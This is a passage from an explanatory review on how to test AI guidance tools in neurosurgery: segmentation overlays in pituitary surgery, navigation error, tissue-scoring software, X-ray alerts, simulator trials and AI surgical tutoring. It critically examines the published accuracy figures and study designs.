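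Using a model at a different hospital is a bigger change. *Frontiers of Innovation and Clinical Application in Endoscopic Endonasal Transsphenoidal Surgery*, a 2026 review, warns that these models are highly sensitive to differences in endoscopes, white balance, bleeding, dirty lenses and surgical style. The London recordings came from Karl Storz endoscopes and those of Agosti and colleagues from Olympus ones, so a model moved between the two hospitals would have to work with a new camera as well as new surgeons.

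None of the pituitary studies described here reports a test at a hospital that supplied no training data. Olei and colleagues, whose detector is for open brain surgery, also used data from a single institution and left outside testing to future work. Until someone does such a test, a published score is best read as an estimate of the software's performance for the hospital or group of surgeons that supplied the videos. A developer could do a fairly simple test by freezing the software and running it on consecutive operations from a new hospital, with surgeons from the new and original hospitals labelling the frames. A developer who then retrained the software on some of those operations would need to test the new version on other patients.

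### What Dice misses

Suppose the true sella covers 1,000 pixels and the software marks 1,000 pixels, of which 900 are correct. The Dice score is 2 × 900 / 2,000, or 0.90. The score would be the same whether the 100 wrong pixels formed a thin rim around the sella or a single patch over the carotid.

In the 12 mm circle used above, 100 pixels cover about 11 mm². They would extend the outline by only 0.3 mm if they were spread evenly around the edge, but a square patch of them on one side would extend it by 3.4 mm there, well over the artery.

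Boundary distance separates the two cases. For each point *a* on the software's outline, the tester finds the nearest point *b* on the true outline, and then takes the largest of these distances:

*d* = maxₐ ( min_b |*a* − *b*| )

Researchers usually repeat the measurement from the true outline to the software's and keep the larger result, called the Hausdorff distance. *Artificial intelligence for intraoperative video analysis in robotic-assisted esophagectomy*, a review of software for operations on the gullet, describes a study that used the Hausdorff distance and Dice as main measures. For the sella, it makes sense to report the outward distance towards each carotid separately, because that is the dangerous direction. An instrument of known width resting on the bone could provide the scale for converting pixels to millimetres.

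Each structure also needs its own score. On the 13 held-out patients, the newer London model had a Dice score of 86.4% for the sella and 21.8% for the carotids. Precision, the share of the marked area that is correct, was 84.7% for the sella and 54.3% for the carotids. Recall, the share of the true structure that the software found, was 88.0% for the sella and 13.6% for the carotids. The software therefore missed more than four-fifths of the labelled artery area, and nearly half of what it marked as artery was something else. Khan and colleagues had set no formal pass mark, but considered a Dice score of about 70% for the sella a reasonable minimum before first use. In the circle example, an outline could meet that standard while sitting nearly 3 mm too far to one side.

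Averages over time can also hide dangerous moments. At 24 frames a second, one minute of overlay contains 1,440 frames. If 99% of them are good, about 14 are bad, and if those are consecutive, the outline is wrong for more than half a second. The tester should record the worst outward distance in each operation and how long it lasted.

The same measurement should include the error caused by the software's delay. If the view moves across the bone at 10 mm a second, a delay of 100 milliseconds puts an otherwise perfect outline 1 mm out of place. A tester can include this error by replaying the recording at normal speed and scoring each outline against the frame on screen when the outline appears.

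### How the newer systems score

*F2PASeg* reports a mean Dice score of 86.35% over six structures in 20 test operations. The carotid ridges scored lowest, at 78.2%, and the floor of the sella highest, at 91.6%. The carotid score is far higher than London's, but the model received a box around each structure every ten frames, so it had to trace the structure's edge but not locate the structure. Three networks that worked without boxes averaged between 24% and 28%, and could detect only the three most obvious structures.

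In an operation, someone would have to draw those boxes more than twice a second. A second program could draw them, but its mistakes would also affect the results. The London software scored 86.4% for the sella, almost the same as the F2PASeg average, but it worked from the picture alone.

The F2PASeg team also addressed the shortage of carotid images by pasting surgical instruments from other recordings onto training frames that showed the rarer structures. The carotid score on the untouched test operations rose from 74.3% to 78.2%, but the training set also grew from 70 cases to 88, which may explain part of the gain. The team describes the model as robust to bleeding, but supports this with sample images and gives no separate score for bloody frames.

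The AENEAS project, which also produced Olei's detector, has a system for pituitary surgery that draws boxes instead of outlines. Staartjes, Sarwin and colleagues (2025), in *AENEAS Project*, trained it on 146 recordings and tested it on 20. Four surgeons performed the operations. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the expert's box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. The score, average precision, reflects both how many structures the system found and how many of its boxes were wrong. It was 70.6 for the floor of the sella, but 32.4 for the left carotid and 21.6 for the right. The same type of detector scores 69.7 on a standard collection of everyday photographs.

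The AENEAS system also estimates how far along the route from nostril to sella the camera is, and uses that estimate to predict where structures not yet visible should appear. Staartjes and colleagues checked this part mainly by eye, comparing the first sighting of each structure with its expected place on the route. They say the current model does not handle anatomy distorted by disease.

| Study | Patients in the test | Main result | Carotid result |
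|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues (patient study) | 13 | Sella: Dice 86.4% | Dice 21.8% |
| *F2PASeg* | 20 | Six structures, with boxes supplied: Dice 86.35% | Dice 78.2% |
| Staartjes and colleagues | 20 | Sixteen classes: average precision 53.4 | Average precision 32.4 (left), 21.6 (right) |
| Agosti and colleagues | 3 | Tumour: Dice 89% | Not tested |

The rows can't be ranked because the tasks, patients and measures differ. In all three studies that tested the carotids, though, the software scored much lower on them than on the sella. Staartjes and colleagues attribute most of the variation between structures to the number of labelled examples. Khan and colleagues also point out that the carotids are not always easy to see, and more labels would help less with that problem.

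### Recognising when to go on

Advice about when to begin the next step needs a different test, because the software has to follow the order of events. The PitVis organisers scored step recognition in two ways and averaged the results. The first score measures how accurately the software labels each frame, with every step counting equally, so that a program can't do well by recognising only the long ones. The second looks at the sequence:

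edit score = 1 / (number of changes needed to correct the predicted sequence)

If the surgeon opens the bone, cuts the dura and removes the tumour, but the software inserts a false return to the bone and then to the dura, correcting the sequence means deleting two steps. The edit score is then 0.5, even if the false return lasted only a few seconds. The best entries used several consecutive frames and did better than programs that judged each frame alone.

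Knowing the current step doesn't show that it is safe to move on, so Zaletel and colleagues drew up their list of the views a surgeon must have first. The list covers three checkpoints: before entering the sella, before starting to close, and at the end of the closure. Before starting to close, for instance, the surgeon should have looked for remaining tumour, identified the normal gland and checked for leaking brain fluid. A view counts as unsafe if it lacks any essential item or shows only one of the two carotid ridges.

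Each item on the list needed 70% agreement, and some fell just short. Experts were split on whether identifying the normal gland was essential when the tumour was large, so the study group decided. A program scored against this list is therefore partly being compared with the study group's own judgement.

The six surgeons who tried out the list on 15 short clips, ten safe and five unsafe, agreed with the reference answer 94% of the time. They gave 1 wrong answer out of 60 on the safe clips and 4 out of 30 (13%) on the unsafe clips, where errors matter most. A test of software should also report these two kinds of error separately. Two surgeons passed one unsafe clip and two passed another. One of these clips had an incomplete view of the carotids, the structures on which current video models also perform worst.

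### Checking the confidence label

To check a confidence label, the tester first decides what counts as a correct outline. For example, it might have to stay off both carotids and extend no more than 1 mm beyond the sella. The tester then groups the frames by the percentage displayed and counts the correct outlines in each group. If 200 frames are labelled "95%" and the label is accurate, about 190 of their outlines should be correct. If only 170 are correct, the true figure is 85%, and the label is ten percentage points too high.

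If the 200 frames were independent, chance would rarely move the count by more than about six, but frames from the same operation are not independent. If all 30 errors came from one patient, the label might be reliable for most people and badly wrong for people with anatomy like that patient's. The tester should therefore repeat the count for each patient, for all repeat operations together and for all giant tumours together.

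The percentage on the London label needs a further check because it is the average probability across the pixels inside the outline. If those probabilities were accurate, "Sella: 92%" would mean that about 92% of the marked area was sella, and the other 8% could still lie over a carotid. On the 13 held-out patients, 84.7% of the marked area was correct, so an accurate label would have averaged about 85% on those frames. Khan and colleagues do not report comparing the label with the outline's accuracy.

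The tester should also use the percentage shown on the screen rather than the network's raw output. The London software smooths the percentage over time, so after an instrument suddenly blocks the view, the old, higher percentage may remain for a moment. If the percentages are consistently too high, the developer can adjust them, but then has to check the adjustment on different patients.

### Inspecting failures and retesting

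After the measurements show which frames went wrong, people have to look at them. A tester can sort the frames by outward distance and watch the worst few seconds of each operation. An instrument may have crossed the view, or blood may have covered a landmark. Sometimes the software is right and the expert's outline is wrong. If the tester corrects only the labels that disagree with the software, the score can only go up, so a surgeon should also recheck a random sample of frames where the label and the software agreed.

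Khan and colleagues used this kind of inspection between operating sessions and found that the carotid outline sometimes marked the wrong area or missed the artery, and that it jumped from frame to frame despite smoothing. They aimed to fix each problem in the next version.

Repeated retraining let the group make the most of scarce data, but it added all 13 held-out patients to the training set before the first operation. The score of 86.4% comes from a model that surgeons never used on a patient. The six operations used four later versions, which could not be tested fairly on any of the original 110 patients.

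Developers can avoid this by setting aside recordings from a group of patients and never training any version on them. They should compare the old and new versions patient by patient, because an update could raise the average score by improving the outline in 18 patients even if it moved the outline onto an artery in the other two. Each time developers use these scores to choose between versions, the software fits those particular patients a little better and the test becomes less reliable, so they need to keep adding recordings of new patients.

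## Testing guidance based on scans, tissue and X-ray images

Testers can score an overlay on live video by comparing it with a surgeon's outline of the same frame. That kind of comparison doesn't detect the main danger in navigation, which is that software can outline an artery perfectly on the scan and still show it several millimetres from its real position in the patient. Software that classifies tissue or analyses X-ray video makes other kinds of mistake, which need separate tests.

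### The distance that matters

The basic measure for navigation is target registration error, or TRE. It is the distance between where the system shows a point and where that point really is:

TRE = |*x*_shown − *x*_true|

Registration matches the scan to the patient's head. The target is whatever the surgeon needs to find or avoid, such as a carotid artery. It usually lies well below the skin that the team used to make the match.

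A good fit at the skin can hide a poor one at depth because the error from a small rotation grows with distance from the pivot. Suppose the scan is rotated by a small angle θ around the bridge of the nose. At a distance *r* from that point, the error is about *r* × sin θ. If the angle is 2 degrees, skin 10 mm away is off by 0.3 mm, too little to notice, but a target 80 mm away is off by 2.8 mm. In practice, the error at a target can be as much as ten times the error at the surface.

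Instrument tracking and brain shift each add an error to the one from matching. If the three errors point in unrelated directions, their typical total is

total ≈ √(*m*² + *t*² + *s*²)

where *m* is the matching error, *t* the tracking error and *s* the brain shift. Take 2.0 mm for matching, 0.5 mm for tracking and 5.1 mm for shift, the average movement at a tumour's deep edge given earlier. The total is √(4.00 + 0.25 + 26.01), or 5.5 mm. If all three errors happen to point the same way, it is 7.6 mm.

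Halving the matching error in this example lowers the typical total error only to 5.2 mm. Better matching therefore helps very little for tumours inside the brain once the tissue has moved. The front wall of the sella does not shift, so the total error there is about 2.1 mm, nearly all of it from matching.

*AI Is "Rewiring" Neurosurgery Through Clinical Decision Support* (Peregrin, 2026) quotes Peter Nakaji, a neurosurgeon in Arizona, as saying that guidance systems can start to detect deformation during an operation, but he gives no measurements. To test such a claim, a developer could pick landmarks, such as branching blood vessels, that are visible in both the old scan and a new one taken during surgery, and measure the TRE at each landmark with the correction off and then on.

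### Printed heads, cadavers and patients

TRE is easiest to measure on a model head, because the tester knows exactly where every target is. Researchers used one to test the Zeta Cranial Navigation System, which uses a 3D camera to match a CT scan to the patient's face and keeps updating the match as the head moves. It is meant for jobs such as placing a drain at the bedside, where the patient's head is not clamped. On a printed head with 46 small pits at known positions, the error stayed below 2 mm in every stationary test, including one with the head turned 30 degrees and much of the face covered. The error also stayed below 2 mm while the head moved at up to 1.8 cm a second in good conditions, or 0.9 cm a second in poor ones.

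The researchers also tested five cadaver heads, where they had no independent way of knowing the true positions. They marked 20 targets on the back of each head, took 20 readings at each target and calculated how much the readings varied. This measures repeatability, so a system that was always wrong by 4 mm in the same direction would get a perfect score. The readings varied more on the cadavers than on the printed head, and the researchers could only say that they expected similar accuracy. Neither the cadaver test nor the printed-head test involved a brain that had shifted.

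Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *The application of augmented reality technology in endoscopic pituitary adenoma surgery*, tested a system more similar to the London overlay. It also draws the carotids, optic nerves and tumour over the endoscope picture, but it takes their shapes from earlier scans. A printed plate that fits the patient's face holds the endoscope on a planned path while a surgeon lines up the shapes with visible landmarks. Three surgeons each did this on five printed skulls, and the group measured the gap between the drawn and real edges of the carotid.

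The average error over the 15 attempts was 2.23 mm, and the worst was 3.45 mm. Only six attempts met the 2 mm target Zhang and colleagues had set. They still call the system reliable, partly because the 95% confidence interval for the average includes 2 mm. But this doesn't show that the system meets its target. Their results section gives the interval as 1.91 to 2.54 mm, which is mostly above 2 mm, so the data are compatible with a system that misses its target on average.

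The group then used the overlay in seven patients, with no injury to a carotid artery or optic nerve. The surgeons checked the overlay against ordinary navigation, for which the paper cites errors of 1.0 to 2.5 mm, but did not measure the overlay's error in these patients. The two systems could agree and both be wrong, especially since the surgeons used navigation to find the landmarks for lining up the overlay. They also had to choose new landmarks partway through, because drilling away the thin bony walls in the sinus removed the old ones.

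### What AI adds to a scan

In Zhang and colleagues' study, a surgeon spent an average of 75 minutes per patient preparing the 3D model and planning the approach. Software that outlines anatomy automatically could cut much of that time, but it would do little to reduce the 2.23 mm error, which the group attributes mainly to the fit of the plate and the alignment of the endoscope.

Automatic outlining on scans therefore needs two tests. The first compares the outlines with those of experts, much as for video, and should include scanners from several manufacturers. The review *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* describes a comparison in which image-reading networks found between 89% and 97% of abnormalities, depending on who made the CT scanner. The second test measures where the outline ends up in the patient.

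AI can also trace nerve pathways, which an ordinary scan does not show. The software uses diffusion MRI, which records how water moves in the brain. Water moves more easily along nerve fibres than across them, so the software can infer where bundles of fibres run. If it correctly draws a pathway for movement 5 mm beyond the edge of a tumour, but the tissue then shifts 5 mm towards the surgeon, the instrument will reach the pathway while the screen still shows a 5 mm gap.

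Software that suggests a route for a needle has the same weakness. A developer can check on the scan that the proposed route stays, say, 3 mm from every blood vessel. But if the navigation error averages 2 mm, follows a bell curve and is equally likely in every direction, about one placement in eight will be off by more than 3 mm. In just under 1 in 100, the needle will be off by more than 3 mm towards a vessel on one particular side. That is a high rate for a needle that might cause a bleed, and the average error alone doesn't show it.

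### Stealth AXiS: the test and the claims

The US Food and Drug Administration cleared Medtronic's Stealth AXiS for brain surgery on 26 March 2026, ten days after clearing it for ear, nose and throat operations, according to MedTech Dive. In the summary published with the decision, Medtronic describes its own testing (FDA, 2026).

In a set-up meant to represent the worst case, the average position error was no more than 2.0 mm and the average angle error no more than 2.0 degrees. An angle error of 2.0 degrees shifts the projected path of an instrument sideways by 2.4 mm over 70 mm. Medtronic's previous navigation software met the same limits, so these figures are not evidence that the new system locates instruments more accurately. Medtronic did no clinical testing, according to the summary. The clearance covers uses in which the surgeon can match the scan to a rigid structure, such as the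 skull. These include tumour removal, where the brain can move inside the skull.

The AI feature in the summary traces nerve pathways automatically. A neural network divides the brain scan into regions, a second program traces likely fibres from the diffusion MRI, and a third filters the results. The surgeon can change the probability threshold for displaying a fibre, so the width of a pathway on the screen depends partly on this setting. The surgeon must verify the pathways before going ahead. Medtronic trained and validated the feature on hundreds of images, including some from patients with disease, and had experts review its performance on scans it had held back. The summary gives no accuracy figure. Experts can't see the fibres on a scan, so a more demanding test would be to apply a small electric current to the brain during surgery and check whether the patient's movement or speech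 changes where the software predicts.

Medtronic and Albany Med make claims that go beyond this evidence. Medtronic's claims for the ear, nose and throat version include sharper anatomical detail and faster responsiveness, according to MedTech Dive. One of the surgeons at Albany Med credits the system with "greater efficiency and safety", but the hospital's announcement has no outcome figures. That first operation was also a poor demonstration of the AI. The navigation would have supplied the positions of the carotids and optic nerves that the surgeon mentions, and automatic tracing of pathways inside the brain probably contributed little to an operation below the brain.

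### Looking for tumour at the edge of a cavity

Navigation cannot identify tissue, and this matters most with gliomas. These tumours start in the brain's supporting cells and spread among healthy cells without a clear edge. After removing most of a glioma, the surgeon has to decide whether the wall of the cavity still contains enough tumour to be worth taking out.

FastGlioma is software for that decision. The surgeon takes a small sample from the wall, and an assistant scans it under a microscope with two laser beams. The difference in frequency between the beams makes particular chemical bonds vibrate, which gives separate signals for fats and proteins. Tumour packed with cells looks different from fatty nerve fibres, so the microscope can produce a detailed picture without freezing or staining the tissue. A neural network then uses the picture to score how heavily tumour has infiltrated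 the tissue.

An earlier network used the same kind of image to identify the type of tumour. Hollon, Pandian and colleagues (2020), in *Near real-time intraoperative brain tumor diagnosis using stimulated Raman histology and deep neural networks*, tested it on samples from 278 patients. It was right 94.6% of the time, compared with 93.9% for pathologists reading conventional slides, and took less than two and a half minutes. However, identifying the type of a lump of tumour is easier than finding a few tumour cells at the tumour's edge.

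Kondepudi, Pekmezci and colleagues (2024) tested FastGlioma on 220 patients from several hospitals in *Foundation models for fast, label-free detection of glioma infiltration*, the main study of the software. It scored samples for infiltration within ten seconds. The area under its curve was 92.1%, meaning that it would score a randomly chosen infiltrated sample higher than a randomly chosen clear one about 92% of the time. It also detected infiltration better than navigation or a dye that makes tumour glow. The study did not measure whether patients live longer or keep more of their abilities when surgeons act on the scores.

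To turn a score into advice, someone must choose a cut-off above which the software flags a sample as tumour. Sensitivity is the share of tumour samples that the software flags, and specificity is the share of clear samples that it passes. With a lower cut-off, the software finds more tumour but also flags more healthy brain.

Surgeons cannot judge from sensitivity and specificity alone how far to trust a single flag, because flags become less reliable as the surgeon removes the tumour and fewer samples contain it. Suppose sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. If 40 of 100 samples contain tumour, the software flags 36 of them and 6 tumour-free ones, so 86% of its flags are right. Later in the operation, perhaps only 10 of 100 samples contain tumour. The software then flags 9 of those and 9 tumour-free ones, so half its flags are wrong.

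The right cut-off also depends on where the sample came from. Let *B* be the benefit of removing tissue that contains tumour and *H* the harm of removing tissue that does not. Removal is worthwhile only if the probability of tumour, *p*, satisfies

*p* > *H* / (*B* + *H*)

In a part of the brain that the patient can manage without, *H* might be a quarter of *B*, and a 20% chance of tumour would justify removal. Next to an area needed for speech, *H* might be nine times *B*, and the surgeon would want to be more than 90% sure. A flag that is right half the time would therefore support removing tissue in the first area but not in the second. The formula is too simple for gliomas, because tissue infiltrated by tumour may still function. Even if the software correctly identifies tumour, removing it could leave the patient unable to speak.

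A correct score on a sample applies only to that piece of tissue, which has been removed from the brain. If tumour remains in a tenth of the cavity wall, there is a 59% chance that five samples from random spots will all miss it. Surgeons choose suspicious spots, so they should do better, but a test that scores only the samples doesn't measure tumour elsewhere in the wall. The team also has to record exactly where each sample came from, and if it uses navigation to do so, brain shift can make the recorded positions wrong.

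### Alerts on X-ray video

Alert software warns doctors when a device moves on the X-ray video during aneurysm coiling. *First-in-human, real-time artificial intelligence assisted cerebral aneurysm coiling* (2024) describes the first series of patients, nine people whose aneurysms had not burst. The software gave an average of 20.0 alerts per procedure for an approaching marker on the coil, 3.0 for movement of the guidewire and 18.3 for a device entering the picture.

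Those averages come to about 372 alerts in total. Reviewers of the recordings judged 92.7% of the alerts correct and found that the software had caught 97.2% of the events it should have. That is roughly 345 correct alerts, 27 false ones and 10 missed events, or about three false alerts and one miss per patient. The paper reports no adverse events.

Similar figures exist for other procedures. *Artificial Intelligence in Neuroendovascular Procedures* (Kono, 2025) reviews results from the same software, which is approved in Japan and used daily at several hospitals there. Kono is chief executive and a shareholder of the company that makes it. *2025 AMA Research Challenge* (2025), a US conference, includes a study of 21 patients having various procedures, with 232 correct alerts, 13 false alerts and 17 missed events. In the table, precision and recall are calculated from numbers of alerts and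 events instead of areas.

| Procedure | Patients or procedures | Precision | Recall | Alerts that doctors acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coiling | 9 | 92.7% | 97.2% | 5 of 26 correct guidewire alerts (19%) |
| Stenting of the carotid (Kono) | 6 | 82% | 94% | 23% |
| Injection of liquid to block a vessel (Kono) | 8 | 100% | 92.0% | 28.3% |
| Various (US study) | 21 | 94.7% | 93.2% | 25 of 59 correct alerts examined (42.4%) |

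The balance between false and missed alerts matters more than either figure alone. In liquid embolisation, the doctor injects a material that hardens and blocks an abnormal vessel. *Pioneering artificial intelligence-based real time assistance for intracranial liquid embolization in humans* (2024) warns that the material can also block the wrong vessel and deprive part of the brain of blood. The software gave no false alerts in those procedures but missed 8% of events. A doctor would probably accept some false alerts if the software missed fewer events.

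The last column of the table is the closest these studies come to measuring usefulness, but it is an imperfect measure. An alert can be correct about a movement that the doctor intended, which may explain why 21 of the 26 correct guidewire alerts in the coiling series led to no adjustment. The US study counted an action if the doctor took it within ten seconds of the alert, but the doctor might have done the same thing without one. Researchers could test this by running the software silently in half the procedures and counting how often doctors correct the same movements.

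Delay also needs to be measured separately. Kono reports a lag of about 0.33 seconds behind the live X-ray picture and says nobody has reported a clinical problem from it. A wire moving at 10 mm a second travels 3.3 mm in that time, which could be most of the way across a small aneurysm. The doctor also has to draw the zones that trigger some alerts, which takes about ten seconds per zone. Testers should therefore record whether a miss came from the network or from a badly placed zone.

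None of these series can show that alerts prevent harm. Physician's Weekly's *IPR in Coil Embolization* describes a study of 2,172 unruptured aneurysms in which 19 burst during coiling, just under 0.9%. At that rate, a series of nine patients would have no ruptures about 92% of the time even without software. By the same calculation as for carotid injuries, a trial would need more than 5,000 patients in each arm to show that alerts halve the rate.

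### How soon the right answer is known

X-ray alerts are the quickest to check, because the recording shows whether the wire crossed the line. A reviewer can check an alert the same day, and a hospital could check every procedure. Judging whether the movement was dangerous is harder, and the recording will not always be enough.

Software that reads tissue samples is checked against a pathologist's reading of the same piece, which usually takes days with conventional slides. Tumour that nobody sampled may show up on a scan soon after the operation, or only when it grows back months or years later. A hospital could therefore find out quite quickly that the software misreads samples, but take much longer to learn that surgeons are leaving tumour behind because of it.

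During the operation, the surgeon can quickly check the navigation system by touching bone with the probe and seeing whether the screen shows the probe in the same place. This check is a poor test of accuracy at a deep target once the brain has moved, so the team needs a new scan. Electrical stimulation can immediately confirm the location of a nerve pathway, but only where the surgeon applies the current. Without that confirmation, the first sign that the guidance showed a pathway in the wrong place may be that the patient wakes up unable to move an arm.

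## Testing surgeons with and without the guidance

Developers have to test the surgeon and the software together. Software that scores well on recordings, scans or tissue samples can still make an operation more dangerous if it distracts the surgeon, and surgeons can still benefit from software that makes mistakes if they spot the mistakes.

A little algebra shows what such a test has to measure. Let *a* be the chance that a surgeon working without guidance opens the bone over a carotid artery. Let *c* be the chance when the surgeon sees a correct outline of the sella, and *w* the chance when the outline is wrong. If the outline is wrong in a share *e* of operations, the overall chance with guidance is

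*e* × *w* + (1 − *e*) × *c*

When a wrong outline is more dangerous than a correct one, this total is lower than *a* only if

*e* < (*a* − *c*) / (*w* − *c*)

Suppose *a* is 4%, *c* is 2% and *w* is 30% in a set of difficult simulated cases. Guidance then helps only if the outline is wrong in fewer than about 7% of cases. Software that was wrong in 10% would raise the risk to 4.8%, but if better training cut *w* to 10%, the same software would lower the risk to 2.8%. If watching a second screen raised *c* above *a*, guidance would do harm even with an outline that was never wrong.

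Tests on recordings can estimate *e*. The other three quantities depend on surgeons.

### Drawing the sella on still images

In the London still-image study, 24 participants, six at each of four levels of experience, outlined the sella on six images each. Their average Dice score was 70.7% without help and 77.5% after they saw the software's outline.

| Group | Dice score alone | Dice score after seeing the outline |
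|---|---|---|
| Medical students | 66.2% | 78.9% |
| Junior trainees | 72.1% | 80.1% |
| Intermediate trainees | 71.6% | 76.3% |
| Specialists | 73.4% | 74.5% |

The software helped most clearly with gross errors. Working alone, participants missed the centre of the sella altogether in 8 of the 144 drawings, but they never missed it after seeing the outline. The specialists had found the centre every time without help.

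The overlap scores are harder to interpret, because part of the gain may be agreement with the way one hospital draws the sella. With the outline, students scored higher than specialists, though they are unlikely to know the anatomy better. The students changed more of their drawings, which brought them closer to the output of software trained on the London group's own labels. A specialist who kept a different but reasonable view of a faint edge would have scored lower.

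Students improved three drawings for each one they made worse (22.2% got worse), and specialists improved about two (16.7% got worse). The exact rates are uncertain because Khan and colleagues count 14 altered drawings among specialists but 19 changed scores.

Participants always did the round with AI second, straight after the first and on the same images. They might have improved some drawings just by looking again, and the study had no comparison group that revised its drawings without the outline. The order may also have hidden some of the harm, because participants had already committed to an answer when they saw the outline. A surgeon who sees it before forming a view may follow it more readily. Because the researchers chose clear frames, the experiment also provides little evidence about how people respond to the software's mistakes in a bloody or distorted view.

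The specialists' gain of about one point is weak evidence of a benefit. Khan and colleagues report it as statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), but their test treats the 36 pairs of drawings as independent even though only six people made them.

### Operating on a simulator

*Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* describes a later randomised crossover trial in which 19 neurosurgeons (15 trainees and four experts) operated on a simulated tumour instead of drawing on pictures. Each removed it once with the overlay and once without, at least two weeks apart. The order was random, so practice did not always favour the AI session. Before the trial, the investigators had asked surgeons to think aloud while using an earlier version, and had improved the pedals and the confidence label in response.

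The main outcome was the OSATS score, an observer's rating of skills such as how gently and efficiently the surgeon works. The average was 19.79 with the overlay and 17.32 without it (*p* = 0.027). Trainees' scores rose from 16.60 to 19.20. The investigators attribute the overall gain to the trainees' improvement and describe the experts' performance as high and stable.

Their own averages, however, suggest that the experts gained about 2.0 points with the overlay, not much less than the trainees' 2.6. The 19 surgeons averaged 19.79 points with it, or about 376 in total. The 15 trainees account for 288 of those, which leaves 88 for the four experts, or 22.0 each. The same calculation for the sessions without the overlay gives the experts an average of 20.0.

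The trial included only four experts, too few to establish whether the overlay helps them. If the change between sessions typically varied by 3 points from one expert to another, the 95% confidence interval for their average gain would run from a loss of nearly 3 points to a gain of nearly 7. A group this small is even less useful for finding rare mistakes. If four experts each saw a wrong outline and all rejected it, the share of experts who would follow it could still be as high as 53% (the 95% upper bound).

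The surgeons also had to work harder. Their average score on a workload questionnaire, which covers mental effort, stress and distraction, rose 19%, from 22.26 to 26.42 (*p* = 0.014). The extra effort may have gone into using the pedals, looking at the second screen, or comparing the outline with their own view, and some of it could fade with practice. All the participants still called the system a useful training tool, and they gave it 75 out of 100 for usability, but these ratings don't rule out that the display could make them miss something.

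A technical score is also an indirect measure of safety, because a surgeon can handle instruments gracefully while opening the bone in the wrong place. Raters can disagree widely too. *Real-Time multifaceted artificial intelligence vs In-Person instruction in teaching surgical technical skills* (Yilmaz, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2024) reports that two blinded experts who used OSATS to score simulated brain tumour operations agreed barely more than they would have by chance (a kappa of 0.02, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A trial should therefore also record where the surgeon opened the bone.

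Simulators leave out some of what makes an operation dangerous. Velicki, Milovancev and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, list emotional pressure, team dynamics, variation in tissue, and responsibility for a patient. These omissions could bias a trial in either direction. A surgeon with nothing at stake may follow an outline just to see what happens, while one working in a quiet room has more attention for checking it. Simulator error rates are therefore better for comparing displays than for predicting injuries in patients.

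### Coaching the hands

Researchers at McGill University in Montreal have tested a different kind of guidance, in which software coaches trainees on how they move their instruments. Medical students use a simulator to remove a virtual brain tumour with forceps and an ultrasonic suction tool, holding handles that mimic the resistance of real tissue. The simulator records their movements and forces 50 times a second, and the software compares these with those of experienced surgeons.

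The first of these trials, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Tutoring vs Expert Instruction* (Fazlollahi, Bakhaidar and colleagues, 2022), compared an AI tutor with human teaching. After each attempt, the tutor gave feedback on four measures: the rate of bleeding, the distance between the instrument tips, and the maximum force and acceleration of the hand holding the forceps. *AI in Surgical Curriculum Design and Unintended Outcomes for Technical Competencies* (Fazlollahi, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2023) then looked for changes in skills the tutor's feedback had not covered. It compared 23 coached students with 23 uncoached students and used 14 neurosurgeons as a benchmark.

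The coached students damaged less healthy tissue than the other students and matched the surgeons on that measure. But they moved their dominant hand and removed tumour more slowly. The two groups of students differed in removal rate by about a third of the surgeons' average rate. In all, 52 measures that the lessons didn't cover changed among the coached students but not among the other students. The researchers tested 180 measures without correcting for the number of tests, so about nine could have changed by chance.

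Slower removal may be worth accepting for less damage, and blinded raters still gave the coached students higher marks for economy of movement. But extra time in a real operation also carries some risk. A trial that measured only the four coached skills would have missed this trade-off.

A later version of the software gives spoken instructions during the simulated operation. It checks performance every 0.2 seconds and intervenes when the student strays too far from the expert level for at least a second. Yilmaz and colleagues compared it in 97 students with in-person teaching by neurosurgery residents and with feedback given only after each attempt. In the last practice run, with the coaching still on, students coached by the software scored 0.33 points higher than those taught in person, on a scale from −1 (novice) to 1 (expert).

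The lead largely disappeared when the coaching stopped. On a more realistic tumour, which students removed without help, the average scores were −0.23 for those coached by the software and −0.26 for those coached by residents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Part of the earlier lead may also have come from the scoring, because the coaching software calculated the scores and the residents did not know which measures it used. Still, the residents' students pressed harder with the forceps as they practised, an error that is difficult to judge by eye.

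*Artificial Intelligence–Augmented Human Instruction and Surgical Simulation Performance* (Giglio, Albeloushi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that combined the two methods, with 87 students in the analysis. One group heard the software's instructions. Another heard residents repeat the same words whenever the software detected an error. In the third group, a resident received the same alerts but explained the problem in his or her own way.

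In the last coached run, students who received personal explanations scored 0.26 points higher than those taught by software alone. In the next run, without coaching, the groups did not differ significantly. On the realistic tumour, also without coaching, the students with personal explanations again scored higher, by 0.20 points. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence-Augmented Human Instruction on Feedback Frequency and Surgical Performance* (Davidovic, Giglio and colleagues, 2025) reports that these students also removed less healthy tissue and used less force with the suction tool. However, one resident gave all the personal explanations, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the teacher's skill.

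*Artificial intelligence augmented tutoring vs expert instruction*, a meta-analysis of four studies with 268 participants, found a modest advantage for AI tutoring of 0.20 points on expert-rated technical skill, with low certainty. Students taught by AI also reported more mental effort from following the teaching, rather than from doing the task. The McGill sessions with spoken coaching each lasted about 90 minutes, with no follow-up. *Artificial intelligence–enhanced microsurgical training*, a review of 13 studies, found that most of them also used single sessions and did not check whether trainees kept their skills. It found only weak evidence that the skills carry over to real surgery.

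### What surgeons miss while following an overlay

Extra mental effort can be dangerous because people who concentrate on one task often miss something unexpected in plain view. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) reviews four experiments that tested whether surgical overlays make it worse.

A 2013 study by Dixon and colleagues is especially relevant to pituitary surgery. Surgeons and trainees steered an endoscope to a target in a cadaver model. Some saw only the ordinary picture, while others also saw outlines of structures such as the carotid arteries and optic nerves. The outlines made steering more accurate. But the model also contained a loose screw and an optic nerve that hung into the sinus, where an instrument could damage it. Of the 17 participants without outlines, 12 noticed at least one of these.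 Only one of the 15 with outlines did, and nobody in that group noticed the nerve.

The table shows how many people noticed each object in the four experiments. A dash means the experiment did not include that condition.

| Experiment | Unexpected object | No guidance | Guidance on a separate screen | Guidance over the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dixon and colleagues, 2013 | Screw | 7 of 17 | – | 1 of 15 |
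| | Displaced optic nerve | 7 of 17 | – | 0 of 15 |
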